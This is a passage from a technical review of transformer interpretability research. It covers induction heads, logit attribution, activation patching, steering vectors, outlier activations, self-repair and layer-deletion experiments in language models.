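1. At "athan", a first-layer head attends to the previous token and writes a vector meaning "the token before this was N".
2. At the second "N", the induction head forms a query for positions that follow an "N". The key at "athan" contains the vector from the first step, so it matches.
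3. The induction head attends to "athan", and its OV matrix raises the logit for "athan".

An ordinary one-layer model can't do this, because the key at "athan" depends only on that token and its position. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested this explanation by changing the architecture so that each key was a learned mixture of the current token's key and the previous one's. Unlike ordinary one-layer models, those with this change went through the same sudden improvement early in training that accompanies induction heads in deeper models.

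The mechanism does not depend on which tokens repeat, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of ordinary text does not help. They also proposed that these heads account for most of a model's ability to predict better as a text goes on. Their evidence was causal in small models, where they switched heads off, but mainly correlational in large ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) supports a large role for induction heads in Qwen2.5 models on one artificial task. Without these heads, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted the sequences no better than chance, and the 3-billion-parameter model did much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

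Trained induction heads are more complicated than the three-step description. Elhage and colleagues first reported that a single first-layer head fed the induction heads in their two-layer model, but a software bug had distorted the measurement. The corrected measurement showed that two of the induction heads also used a head that attends to the last several tokens.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, measured how much the simple account leaves out. In another two-layer attention-only model, they kept the paths included in the account and fed unrelated text through the induction heads' other paths. On their scale, 100% means the loss on every token is unchanged, and 0% is as bad as cutting off the induction heads. The simple account scored 28.2%. Letting the heads also receive tokens through first-layer heads that attend to their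 own position raised the score to 48.6%, and allowing matches of up to three tokens raised it to 55.2%. One of the induction heads also copied certain tokens regardless of what came before them, and including the paths for this raised the score to 73.5%.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how induction heads form during training. In a simplified task and architecture, only three directions in the space of all weights accounted for their emergence, and the time they took to form grew with the square of the text's length.

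### Comparison with the paths of 2016

If the attention patterns are held fixed, the output of a two-layer model expands in the same way as the derivative of two residual blocks. Writing H₁ and H₂ for the combined effect of each layer's heads,

(I + H₂)(I + H₁) = I + H₁ + H₂ + H₂H₁.

With 12 heads per layer, this gives one direct path, 24 paths through one head and 144 through two. A head with a fixed attention pattern is linear, so the output splits exactly into a sum over these paths. In the unravelled view of Veit and colleagues, only the gradient split into separate paths, because the blocks were nonlinear. Elhage and colleagues note that Dong and colleagues had already derived this structure in their work on rank collapse.

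The first of the result's two restrictions is that it holds the attention pattern fixed. Attention weights depend on the text through a softmax, so the expansion explains the logits for one text, given where the heads attended. It doesn't predict what happens when a change in one path causes a later head to attend elsewhere. Composition through Q and K changes where later heads attend, so Elhage and colleagues needed a separate expansion of the attention scores to explain induction heads.

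The second restriction is that the expansion leaves out normalisation and MLPs. Normalisation divides by the spread, which rescales the paths by an amount that varies from text to text, so paths that pass through different normalisations are hard to compare. MLPs are a bigger obstacle, because they are nonlinear and contain about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. An MLP's output can't be divided among the paths that lead into it.

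Within these limits, Elhage and colleagues measured how much paths of each length lower the loss. They first ran the model to save its attention patterns. In a second run they imposed those patterns but added zeros to the stream in place of the heads' outputs, which left only the direct path, and they saved what each head would have added. In a third run they added the saved outputs, which brought in paths through one head, and each further run extended the paths by one head. Paths through two heads made little difference in their two-layer model. Most of the reduction in loss came from second-layer heads acting on the embeddings. Short paths therefore dominated, as they had for Veit and colleagues, but the expansion of the output left out some of the first layer's most important work, which was helping to determine where the second-layer heads attended.

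### Splitting a logit

The split of the logits described in the introduction can be written out for a single word. Let u be the word's row of the unembedding. Leaving out the final normalisation, its logit is

u · embedding + Σ u · (attention outputs) + Σ u · (MLP outputs).

Researchers call this direct logit attribution and still use it, for example in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026). The attention terms split further by head and by the token each head attended to, as *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) explains.

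*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used such projections to study how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some late heads attended to a name and wrote in the direction that raises its logit. Two others wrote in the opposite direction, lowering the correct name's logit. The paper suggests that these two heads might protect the model from overconfidence.

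A sum can always be split into its terms, so the arithmetic would hold even if the shared-channel reading were wrong. But a term might not reflect what its component contributes to the prediction. If later components routinely rewrote the stream, some large terms would cancel each other.

This happened with the erased head that Janiak and colleagues studied. When the model completed "either on the top or on the" with "bottom", attribution indicated that the head favoured "bottom" over "top". But replacing the head's input with unrelated text left its apparent contribution unchanged, so the contribution did not depend on the sentence. Across many tokens, the six erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the head's apparent effect on the logits. Attribution is therefore more convincing when an intervention supports it. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026), for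 instance, attribution suggested that certain heads in a puzzle-solving model rule out digits already placed in their own rows or columns. Removing the heads' specific output weakened this effect in those rows or columns but not elsewhere.

### Patching activations and paths

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher runs the model on the first prompt and saves the activation at one layer and position. The researcher then runs the model on the second prompt, replacing the corresponding activation with the saved one. If the model's answer moves from "Rome" toward "Paris", the saved activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

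An unchanged answer doesn't always mean that the information was elsewhere, although *PatchLens* interprets it that way. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two parts, A and B, that feed a third. If the third part needs both, copying the right activation into A alone doesn't restore the answer. Corrupting A alone also leaves the answer unchanged when either input is enough. This second case occurs in GPT-2 small, where backup heads take over when Wang and colleagues switch off the heads that normally supply the name.

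Activation patching would work in a network with no residual connections, so we learn little about the shared channel from a successful patch. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, is more informative because it changes a component's contribution to the input of only one later component. Because the stream is additive, this only requires subtracting one vector and adding another. They used it to find four heads that change the queries of the name-copying heads, directing those heads away from "John", the repeated name. If later components responded to the stream as an undivided whole, we would expect such a narrow change to do almost nothing or to disturb much unrelated behaviour.

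Path patching also gives a meaning to paths through nonlinear blocks. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give each path its own copy of the input. For two blocks, the output is

F₂(F₁(x₃) + x₂) + F₁(x₁) + x₀,

and all four copies are normally equal. Take the first two blocks of the example in the introduction, where F₁ halves its input and F₂ returns the excess over 4. With an input of 4, the output is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Setting only x₃ to 0 removes the path through both blocks and lowers the output to 6. Setting only x₂ to 0 removes the path through the second block alone and also lowers it to 6. Each path appears to be worth 2, but the second block added only 2 in total. Interventions can therefore measure the importance of a path in a nonlinear network, but the results need not add up.

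The same problem affects patching experiments that change one component at a time. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) point out that they can miss an effect that appears only when two components change together. They tested one connection in the GPT-2 small circuit by changing an upstream head while holding the output of a name-copying head fixed. If the stream only adds, and later components react little to the combination, the fixed output should have the same effect on the logits as before. In the median run, its effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size. A replication on 24 new prompts met its preset criteria, but Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory because their comparison with control heads was unresolved.

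### Steering by addition

If components communicate by adding vectors, a researcher can add one too. Alexander Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted the second stream vector at some layer from the first. They then added a multiple of the difference to the stream while the model processed another text:

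x′ = x + c · (x₊ − x₋).

The direct effect on the logits is c · U(x₊ − x₋), apart from normalisation. Any further effect comes through later components that read the added vector.

Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2 XL raised the share of continuations that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%. The vector also improved the model's predictions on sentences about weddings and left its predictions on other sentences about as good as before. The effect was strongest when the vector was added at around layer 6 of 48 and declined after that. Since the vector can reach the logits directly from any layer, this decline suggests that much of the effect came through later components, although the vector itself also changes with the layer.

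Alexander Turner and colleagues steered a model on one prompt with vectors taken from another, which made most of the topics they tried more frequent, though not "art". This supports the idea that later components read some directions consistently, because a vector would be expected to act like noise in a new prompt if its direction meant something different in every text. However, a model can respond to a vector that it would never produce by itself, so successful steering does not show that the model normally uses that direction to pass on the topic.

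## Testing the shared-channel account, 2022 to 2026

Elhage and colleagues derived the shared-channel account from very small transformers. If it also holds for ordinary language models, components should communicate through small subspaces of the stream, and no single coordinate should be special. The components' contributions should add up, and virtual weights should show which components work together.

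### Small channels between attention heads

Wang and colleagues had found heads in GPT-2 small that direct the name-copying heads away from "John", the repeated name. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) called these inhibition heads and searched the weights for the channel that carries their signal.

The 2021 framework had included a score for how much one head reads of what another writes:

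score = ‖W₂W₁‖ / (‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖).

Here W₁ is the earlier head's OV matrix, W₂ is the matrix through which the later head reads, and ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W. The score was mostly noise in GPT-2 small, where pairs of heads that interact in practice did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

A connection between two heads that uses only one direction can have little effect on a score computed over the whole matrix. Suppose an earlier head writes along 64 equally strong directions in GPT-2's 768-dimensional stream, and a later head reads a 64-dimensional subspace. A random direction has about 29% of its length in that subspace. If one of the 64 directions lies entirely inside the subspace and the other 63 are random, the score for the whole matrix rises by only 8%, but that one direction's score is 3.5 times that of a random direction.

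Merullo and colleagues used the singular value decomposition, which splits a head's OV matrix into 64 components that each read from one direction and write to one direction. One component of an inhibition head in layer 8 scored five standard deviations above the head's average. Another head, which detects repeated tokens, reached the inhibition heads mainly through two components. These channels occupy one or two of the stream's 768 dimensions.

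Deleting the highest-scoring component of a single inhibition head usually cut the name-copying head's preference for the right name by 7 to 14%, even though the other 63 components and the other inhibition heads stayed in place. Merullo and colleagues also replaced a head's output with multiples of the channel's direction. Depending on the sign of the multiple, the name-copying head attended less to the first name in the sentence or to the second, whichever names they were, so the channel carries a position in the text rather than a particular name.

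They then tried a task with more than two candidates. The prompt lists several objects, repeats all but one in a different order, and leaves the model to supply the missing one. One channel could only direct attention to the first or last object. Three components from the inhibition heads, which span a three-dimensional subspace, could direct attention to any object in a short list. When the researchers set the values of these components to points on a grid, they found that each position in the list had its own region of the subspace. With around nine or ten objects, the regions became small and began to break up.

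Setting the three values to the region for the correct answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly the same as the unmodified model's with four. The intervention required knowing the correct answer's position in the list, so it doesn't solve the task, but it shows that later heads can use this subspace better than the model normally does. The crowding may help explain why longer lists are harder.

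This prediction holds but is hard to use. Merullo and colleagues found channels into queries and values but none into keys, although induction heads form through key composition. They also started from connections that other researchers had established. In models with rotary position embeddings, such as Llama, a position-dependent rotation comes between the query and key matrices, so the score for composition through queries or keys has no simple equivalent.

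### Coordinates that stand out

The 2021 rotation argument implies that no coordinate of the stream has a special role, so a large feature should contribute only about 1/√d of its size to each of the d coordinates. But Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates in large transformers hold values up to 20 times larger than any others.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied this in a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 dimensions. To detect special coordinates without choosing a threshold, they measured kurtosis, the average fourth power of the entries' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. A vector pointing in a random direction has a kurtosis of about 3. A vector with 999 entries of size 1 and one of size 30 has a kurtosis of about 225. The stream's kurtosis was far above 3, but it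 fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

The researchers then looked for what was breaking the symmetry. Layer normalisation treats coordinates separately in small ways, but the outliers remained when they used a version that does not. Rounding errors were another possible cause, since computers store numbers with limited precision. However, rotating a trained model's weights barely changed its loss, so the finished model did not depend on its original coordinates.

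They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. When every layer used the same rotation, the stream's kurtosis was about 3, but the outliers reappeared in the coordinates in which the layers computed. When every reading and writing step used a different rotation, the outliers almost disappeared from those coordinates too. Both models performed as well as the ordinary one. Layers that share coordinates therefore seem to build the outliers together, without needing them for good performance.

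Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suspected that the Adam optimiser was the cause. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's past gradients. If the gradient is (3, 4) at every step, Adam moves equally along both axes, whereas ordinary gradient descent moves along (3, 4). If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), both methods move straight along it. Adam's path therefore depends on the choice of axes, unlike that of gradient descent.

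Later experiments support this suspicion. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports that a 12-million-parameter model trained with ordinary gradient descent had no special coordinates. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with Muon, an optimiser that does not favour individual coordinates. The model's excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) was 0.04, whereas standard models reached 1,818.56. The team also simplified the normalisation and added a learned projection after the embedding, so the optimiser may not be the only cause of the difference.

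The prediction about coordinates fails for models trained in the usual way. The argument from rotation is still correct, but it only describes the functions a transformer can compute. The account also has to include how training selects among them.

### What the massive activations do

The most extreme outliers, called massive activations, occur at only a few tokens, typically including the first. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them through Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 sublayers, the fourth writes the extreme values and the 62nd cancels them by adding nearly opposite values. The sublayers in between typically add 100 to 1,000 times less to those coordinates, so the extreme values persist in the sum. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that without residual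 connections, massive activations still form in early layers but largely fail to spread through the network.

After normalisation, a token with a massive activation gives the next sublayer nearly the same vector whatever the token's other content. Suppose one entry of a 4,096-dimensional vector is 1,000 and the others are 1 or −1. Dividing by the root mean square, as Llama does, reduces the large entry to about 64 and the others to about 0.06 or −0.06. Sun and colleagues therefore compare massive activations to built-in parameters. Many attention heads give such tokens, known as attention sinks, a large share of their attention weight regardless of meaning.

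Chance in training largely determines which coordinate becomes massive. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three versions of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random seed. No two versions shared any of their three largest coordinates at the sink token. In the default version, the final top three had settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Stronger weight decay made the activations peak earlier and at a lower value.

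Researchers still disagree about whether massive activations are necessary. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a protected channel used only to produce the output. Massive activations formed again inside it, which the paper takes as evidence that they have a function. By contrast, *S2D* (2026) attributes their extreme size mainly to Adam-type optimisers. *TWEO* describes an extra loss term that reduces outliers from over 10,000 to under 20 with comparable performance. Sun and colleagues suppressed the activations by changing the normalisation, without making language modelling worse.

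The two sets of results are compatible if something else could serve the same function as the massive activations. McClendon and colleagues cite earlier work in which these activations did not form once a model had explicit, learnable attention biases. Their re-formation in a protected channel shows that ordinary training reliably produces them, but not that a model needs them.

### Self-repair

What a component adds to the stream does not necessarily show how much the output depends on it, because later components may behave differently when it is missing.

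A component's direct effect on a logit is the change caused by what it adds to the residual stream, with every other component's output held fixed. Its total effect is the change when researchers remove the component and let later ones respond. Suppose a head directly raises the correct token's logit by 0.5, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Later components have made up the other 0.3, an effect researchers call self-repair.

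McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured how later components compensate for a disrupted attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt. When the replaced layer was near the middle of the model, where the effect was strongest, later components restored about 70% of the answer's lost logit. In some cases a later attention layer raised the answer's logit more than before. Late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the model's leading answer also lowered it less.

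At layer 23 of 32, the lost direct effect explained 92% of the variation in the compensation. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads develop because training with dropout randomly disables parts of the model. But Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads from several families of models as they processed ordinary text. For many late heads, the rest of the model compensated for the removal, an effect called self-repair. The compensation varied widely from token to token and was usually incomplete, though it sometimes exceeded the effect of removing the head. Some self-repair occurred even for heads in the last layer of a model whose attention and MLP sublayers run in parallel, where no head or MLP comes after the removed head.

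The only thing left to respond there is the final normalisation. If S is its divisor before the removal and S′ the divisor afterwards, the logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect).

Removing a head whose output points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream shortens the vector. The normalisation divisor therefore falls from S to S′, and every remaining contribution grows by the ratio S/S′. If the original logit is 15, the ratio is 1.02 and the removed direct effect is 0.5, the logit changes by (15 × 0.02) − (0.5 × 1.02) = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. Normalisation alone offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss.

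Across many layers, Rushing and Nanda found that normalisation restored around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as a rough guide because the fractions were so erratic that they had to limit each one to between 0 and 100%. A few MLP neurons restored some of the rest. They had been lowering the correct token's logit, and lowered it less once the head was gone. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of 11,008 neurons restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved differed from prompt to prompt.

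Self-repair fits the refinement account quite well. If several heads can do the same task and each acts only if the task is still undone, a later head will take over when an earlier one fails. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backups of the name-copying heads the stream that the name-copying heads normally read, the backups began to copy names too. However, induction heads did not seem to have replacements, so this explanation covers only some of what heads do.

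### Backups and counterweights

A component that compensates may have been active all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this in four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of simply removing that signal, the researchers varied its strength λ from 1, its normal value, through 0 to −1, the value for the opposite verdict. They then measured the contribution of 81 later directions, mostly single neurons, and compared it with a straight line:

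contribution = own + γλ.

If own is 1 and γ is −2, the contribution is −1 in the intact model and 1 when λ is 0. An experimenter who tried only those two settings would see a component that worked against the answer in the first and apparently began to support it in the second. The same linear rule produces both values, so no new mechanism has switched on.

The slope γ differed reliably from zero for 68 of the 81 directions. Of these, 52 were counterweights, with a negative slope, and 16 passed the signal on. The lines also predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths that Ahmad and colleagues had left out of the fit. The proportion of counterweights may not be typical, because the researchers chose directions whose output weights favoured or suppressed words for truth or falsity. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than in Rushing and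 Nanda's experiments, so its share depends heavily on what researchers remove and how they measure the response.

Counterweights may not explain every case in which later heads compensate for a removed one. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information from the context in Pythia-410M, one after another. Heads that had been suppressing the answer gradually stopped, as counterweights would, while backup heads contributed more. When the experiment removed only the retrieval heads' direct input to selected later heads, the suppressing heads still responded but the backup heads did not. The backup heads must therefore be reacting to an indirect effect of the removal.

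Backups also make it hard to measure a component's importance by removing it alone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked GPT-2 small's heads by the effect of removing each from the intact model. A known backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. The figure was 94% when the three main name-copying heads were removed first and the remaining heads were ranked by how much their importance had grown.

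Later components also cancel earlier ones in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between the contributions of different layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers had an average cosine of around −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. If two contributions have equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means the second removes a fifth of the first. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

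When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. This pattern was absent early in training and developed later. It did not appear in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. Much of the evidence for the shared-channel account comes from GPT-2, so that evidence may give too simple a picture of newer models.

The additive part of the account needs amending. Contributions add exactly, but a component's direct effect covers only one route to the output, while its causal effect also includes how all later components respond and the change in normalisation. The two effects can differ severalfold or have opposite signs. Rushing and Nanda point out that this matters less for finding a circuit's main components, because a few components are far more important than the rest. It matters more for borderline components and for any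 claim about how much a component contributes.

### Reading a one-layer model from its virtual weights

Because of superposition, some large virtual weights serve no purpose. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* measured how much this hinders understanding a whole model from its weights.

To get interpretable units, Nicholas Turner and colleagues replaced the MLP with 4,096 learned features and kept a correction for the small part of its output that the features did not reproduce. They then wrote out every connection between inputs, features and logits as a virtual weight. The inputs are 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, so there are 5,120 × 4,096, or about 21 million, direct connections from inputs to logits alone. Each of the four attention heads adds about 68 million more. The total is about 331 million virtual weights, for a model with 2.9 million parameters.

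In one example, the model correctly predicted "E" after "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", though none of its three routes to the output ranked "E" first. The direct route ranked " Mrs" first, attention ranked "ely" first, and the MLP ranked "ATION" first. The model still predicted "E" because all three routes gave it a fairly high score. The largest direct weight from "IN" was the harmful link to "utions".

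Nicholas Turner and colleagues judged each weight by two measures. Its helpfulness is the average rise in loss when someone removes it. Its effectiveness estimates how much it changes the model's output, for better or worse. For a weight w that leads to a logit, the effectiveness is

½ w² · average of s²p(1 − p),

where s is the strength of the source and p is the probability that the model gives the target token. A weight of 2 toward a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of 0.0002 when s is 1. A weight of 1 toward a token with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105, about 500 times as much. This is how the link from "IN" to "utions" can be the largest and yet have about a thousandth of the effectiveness of the token's most effective links.

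The size of a weight was only weakly related to its helpfulness for "IN". The relation was stronger for a feature that responds to Chinese text, where the largest weights promoted Chinese characters and punctuation and were very helpful. For a feature that responds to line breaks, the largest positive weights came from token positions. A second set of position weights, acting through attention, nearly cancelled them, so they were less important than their size suggested.

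Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, many only slightly.

Virtual weights are therefore accurate but hard to use. In the true-or-false experiments of Ahmad and colleagues, the alignment between a core neuron's output weights and a later direction's input weights predicted how strongly the two interacted, with a rank correlation of 0.73. But identifying the useful connections in the one-layer model required running it on hundreds of millions of tokens.

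Even with a perfect ranking, covering 90% of the total helpfulness would mean reading an estimated 2.43% of the weights. That is about eight million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Nicholas Turner and colleagues doubt that a better ranking would help much, and suggest looking for a different set of features that would allow far more of the connections to be dropped.

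## Deleting, swapping and repeating layers in language models, 2023 to 2026

Tracing individual connections covers only a small part of a model at a time. Deleting, reordering or repeating whole layers is a coarser test, but it can cover the entire network, and researchers have now carried the image-network lesions of 2016 over to language models. (A layer again means attention plus MLP.)

### Deleting or swapping one layer

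*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports an early version of the deletion test. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other layer barely raised the model's perplexity.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. They deleted each layer in turn, swapped each pair of neighbouring layers, and compared the predictions with those of the intact model. According to their summary, the altered models kept 72 to 95% of the original accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. The first layer was again the exception, since deleting it made the models very uncertain about every next token. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia but not in GPT-2.

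Swapping two layers in the middle of the network did less harm than deleting one of them. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some operations can run in either order. They suspect that the models are robust because they contain ensembles of shallow subnetworks, as Veit and colleagues had argued for ResNets. But the expansion into paths gives a simpler reason why swaps do less harm. For two neighbouring layers, its terms include the slopes J₁ and J₂ and their product, J₂J₁. Swapping the layers changes only the product, to J₁J₂, while deleting the second layer removes both J₂ and J₂J₁. If each layer changes the stream only a little, the products are small and a swap does less harm than a deletion. This holds whether the layers refine an estimate, act as an ensemble or add unrelated information. The result still suggests that neighbouring layers in the middle of these models depend little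 on each other's output.

Lad and colleagues used the pattern of damage, along with other measurements, to propose four stages of processing:

| Stage | Proposed function | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | joins fragments into words and names | attention goes mostly to nearby tokens; deleting the first layer is catastrophic |
| Feature engineering | builds features of the text's meaning | researchers can read more facts from the stream, but the logit lens shows little progress toward the next token |
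| Prediction ensembling | turns features into candidate next tokens | MLP neurons that promote particular tokens appear |
| Residual sharpening | removes features that no longer help | neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

If this is right, no single account applies to all of a model's layers. In the second stage, later layers build on what earlier ones supply, while the last two stages look more like refinement. Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries between stages as fuzzy and the stages themselves as averages, so the processing of a particular token may not follow them.

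### Removing many layers

*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) removed many layers at once. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models could lose up to half of their layers with little drop in accuracy. But on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, the accuracy of Llama 2 70B fell as soon as any layers were removed.

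The paper concludes that reasoning probably needs the deeper layers. But MMLU scores also held up when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and HellaSwag scores fell even though that test involves no calculation. The losses on GSM8K and HellaSwag followed the rise in perplexity, so MMLU may just be less sensitive to damage to the model. An MMLU answer stays right as long as the model ranks the correct option above the other three, whereas a written solution to a mathematics problem can go wrong at any token.

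In *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) and related studies, researchers skipped layers, swapped them or ran several in parallel. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) recount in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that models withstood these changes on most tasks, but that every study found mathematics to be an exception. Running layers in parallel removes exactly the paths that pass through more than one of them. The short-path account can explain why this usually does little harm, but the exception suggests that longer paths matter for mathematics.

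### How Llama 3.1 70B uses its layers

Csordás and colleagues therefore chose mathematics to study how layers depend on one another. They made most of their measurements on Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model from Meta, using only ten GSM8K problems, but repeated the main measurements on other Llama and Qwen models.

They first compared the length of each layer's addition with the length of the stream it joins. This ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. The drop was largest for attention. The cosine between the addition and the stream changed sign at the same depth. After an early positive phase, it was mostly negative in the first half, where layers partly erased what the stream held, and positive in the second half, where they strengthened it. The cosine is a crude guide, though, because a layer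 that erases one feature while writing another shows up only as erasing.

Csordás and colleagues next tested causal effects by skipping one layer, letting the effect spread, and measuring how much each later layer's addition changed. They recorded the largest change over all tokens and prompts to avoid missing layers that matter only occasionally. Later additions changed greatly when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model and much less when it was in the second half, but the model's output changed about as much in both cases.

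The late layers therefore do important work but depend little on one another. The short-path and refinement accounts both fit this half of the model, since its layers act almost in parallel and each adjusts the prediction. The first half looks more like a sequence in which layers build on earlier results.

A variant of the test skipped the layer only up to a certain token and measured the effect only on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network then had little effect, except for a few layers at the very top. Late layers mainly adjust the prediction at the current position, and the first half supplies most of the information that later positions use. This is consistent with the logit lens results, in which predictions began to approach the final output at about the same depth.

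Csordás and colleagues also removed one layer's addition from the input of a single later layer, without letting the change spread further. A few pairs of layers interacted strongly, including some whose layers were far apart. The shared-channel account predicts this pattern better than gradual refinement does.

Ten problems are a small sample, and others might have revealed rarer uses of the late layers. But recording the largest effect instead of the average makes it harder to conclude that a layer does nothing, so the finding of weak effects on future tokens is more convincing.

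### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model solves a problem step by step within one pass, each step needs the result of the previous one. Later steps should then happen in later layers, and problems with more steps should use more layers.

To look for this, Csordás and colleagues replaced one token's stream vector with an average vector at a chosen layer, which shows how deep into the model the token's information still matters. For an arithmetic question in Llama 3.1 8B, every token mattered until about the middle layers, and the tokens for later steps mattered to no greater depth than the others. The results for a two-step factual question were less clear.

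They also computed a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's influence on future tokens. The score did not rise with difficulty in MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, or with the number of steps per question in MQuAKE, a set of factual questions. They used 20 examples at each level.

These results are evidence against the idea that models use more layers when a problem needs them, but they do not rule out that later layers build on intermediate results from earlier ones. In the Jacobian-lens experiments on Claude Opus 4.5, the intermediate results of a sum appeared one after another in the last third of the layers, a pattern that Csordás and colleagues looked for in Llama and did not find. Llama may also handle harder problems by writing more tokens, which a measure of depth per token would miss.

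In another test, Csordás and colleagues examined what a deeper model does with its extra layers by training a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B (28 layers) to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B (48 layers). Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model spread the same computation over more, smaller steps. However, the researchers measured the error relative to the whole stream vector, so a small addition containing new information would barely have affected it. They also found that, among 132 open models, deeper ones scored higher even after controlling for other measures of scale.

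Small models trained from scratch on mathematics did use more depth for later steps. The effect was stronger when the models had to learn to predict only the answers, not the questions, and strongest in a design that reuses its layers. Transformers can therefore learn to combine steps across layers, but ordinary language-model training may discourage it.

Reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, do not seem to use their layers differently from base models. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, compared Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. One of their measures of effective depth is the layer at which the cosine turns from negative to positive. On GSM8K, that layer was 65% of the way through both 14-billion-parameter models,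 73% through the 32-billion base model and 67% through its reasoning version. It was not consistently deeper on harder tasks.

Two measures based on the logit lens mostly gave much higher values, between 75 and 97%. One of them put the smallest reasoning model's effective depth at 7% on GSM8K but at 75% and 89% on two other tasks. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are unstable. They found no sign of deeper processing in reasoning models, but their tests could have missed a modest change.

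### Why late layers add less

Late layers are weak partly because each layer adds its output to a growing stream. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) makes the same variance argument for transformers as De and Smith did for ResNets. If the layers' additions all have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, their squared lengths add up, so after 100 additions the stream has a length of about 10. The next addition then turns it by only about six degrees. A late layer could compensate by adding longer vectors, but this requires large weights, which weight decay discourages, as Csordás and colleagues point out.

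The layer's effect on the gradient shrinks too. A pre-norm block divides the stream by its spread σ before reading it, so the block's derivative has the form I + J/σ. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) restates an argument by Sun and others for the case in which the stream's variance grows exponentially. If σ starts at 1 and rises by 10% per layer, the factors 1/σ for all the layers after the 50th add up to less than a tenth of the first layer's factor. Those layers, however many there are, together do little more than copy their input. Sun and others named this the curse of depth in 2025. The stream grows this fast only if the layers add longer and longer vectors to it, so the first calculation describes a milder case.

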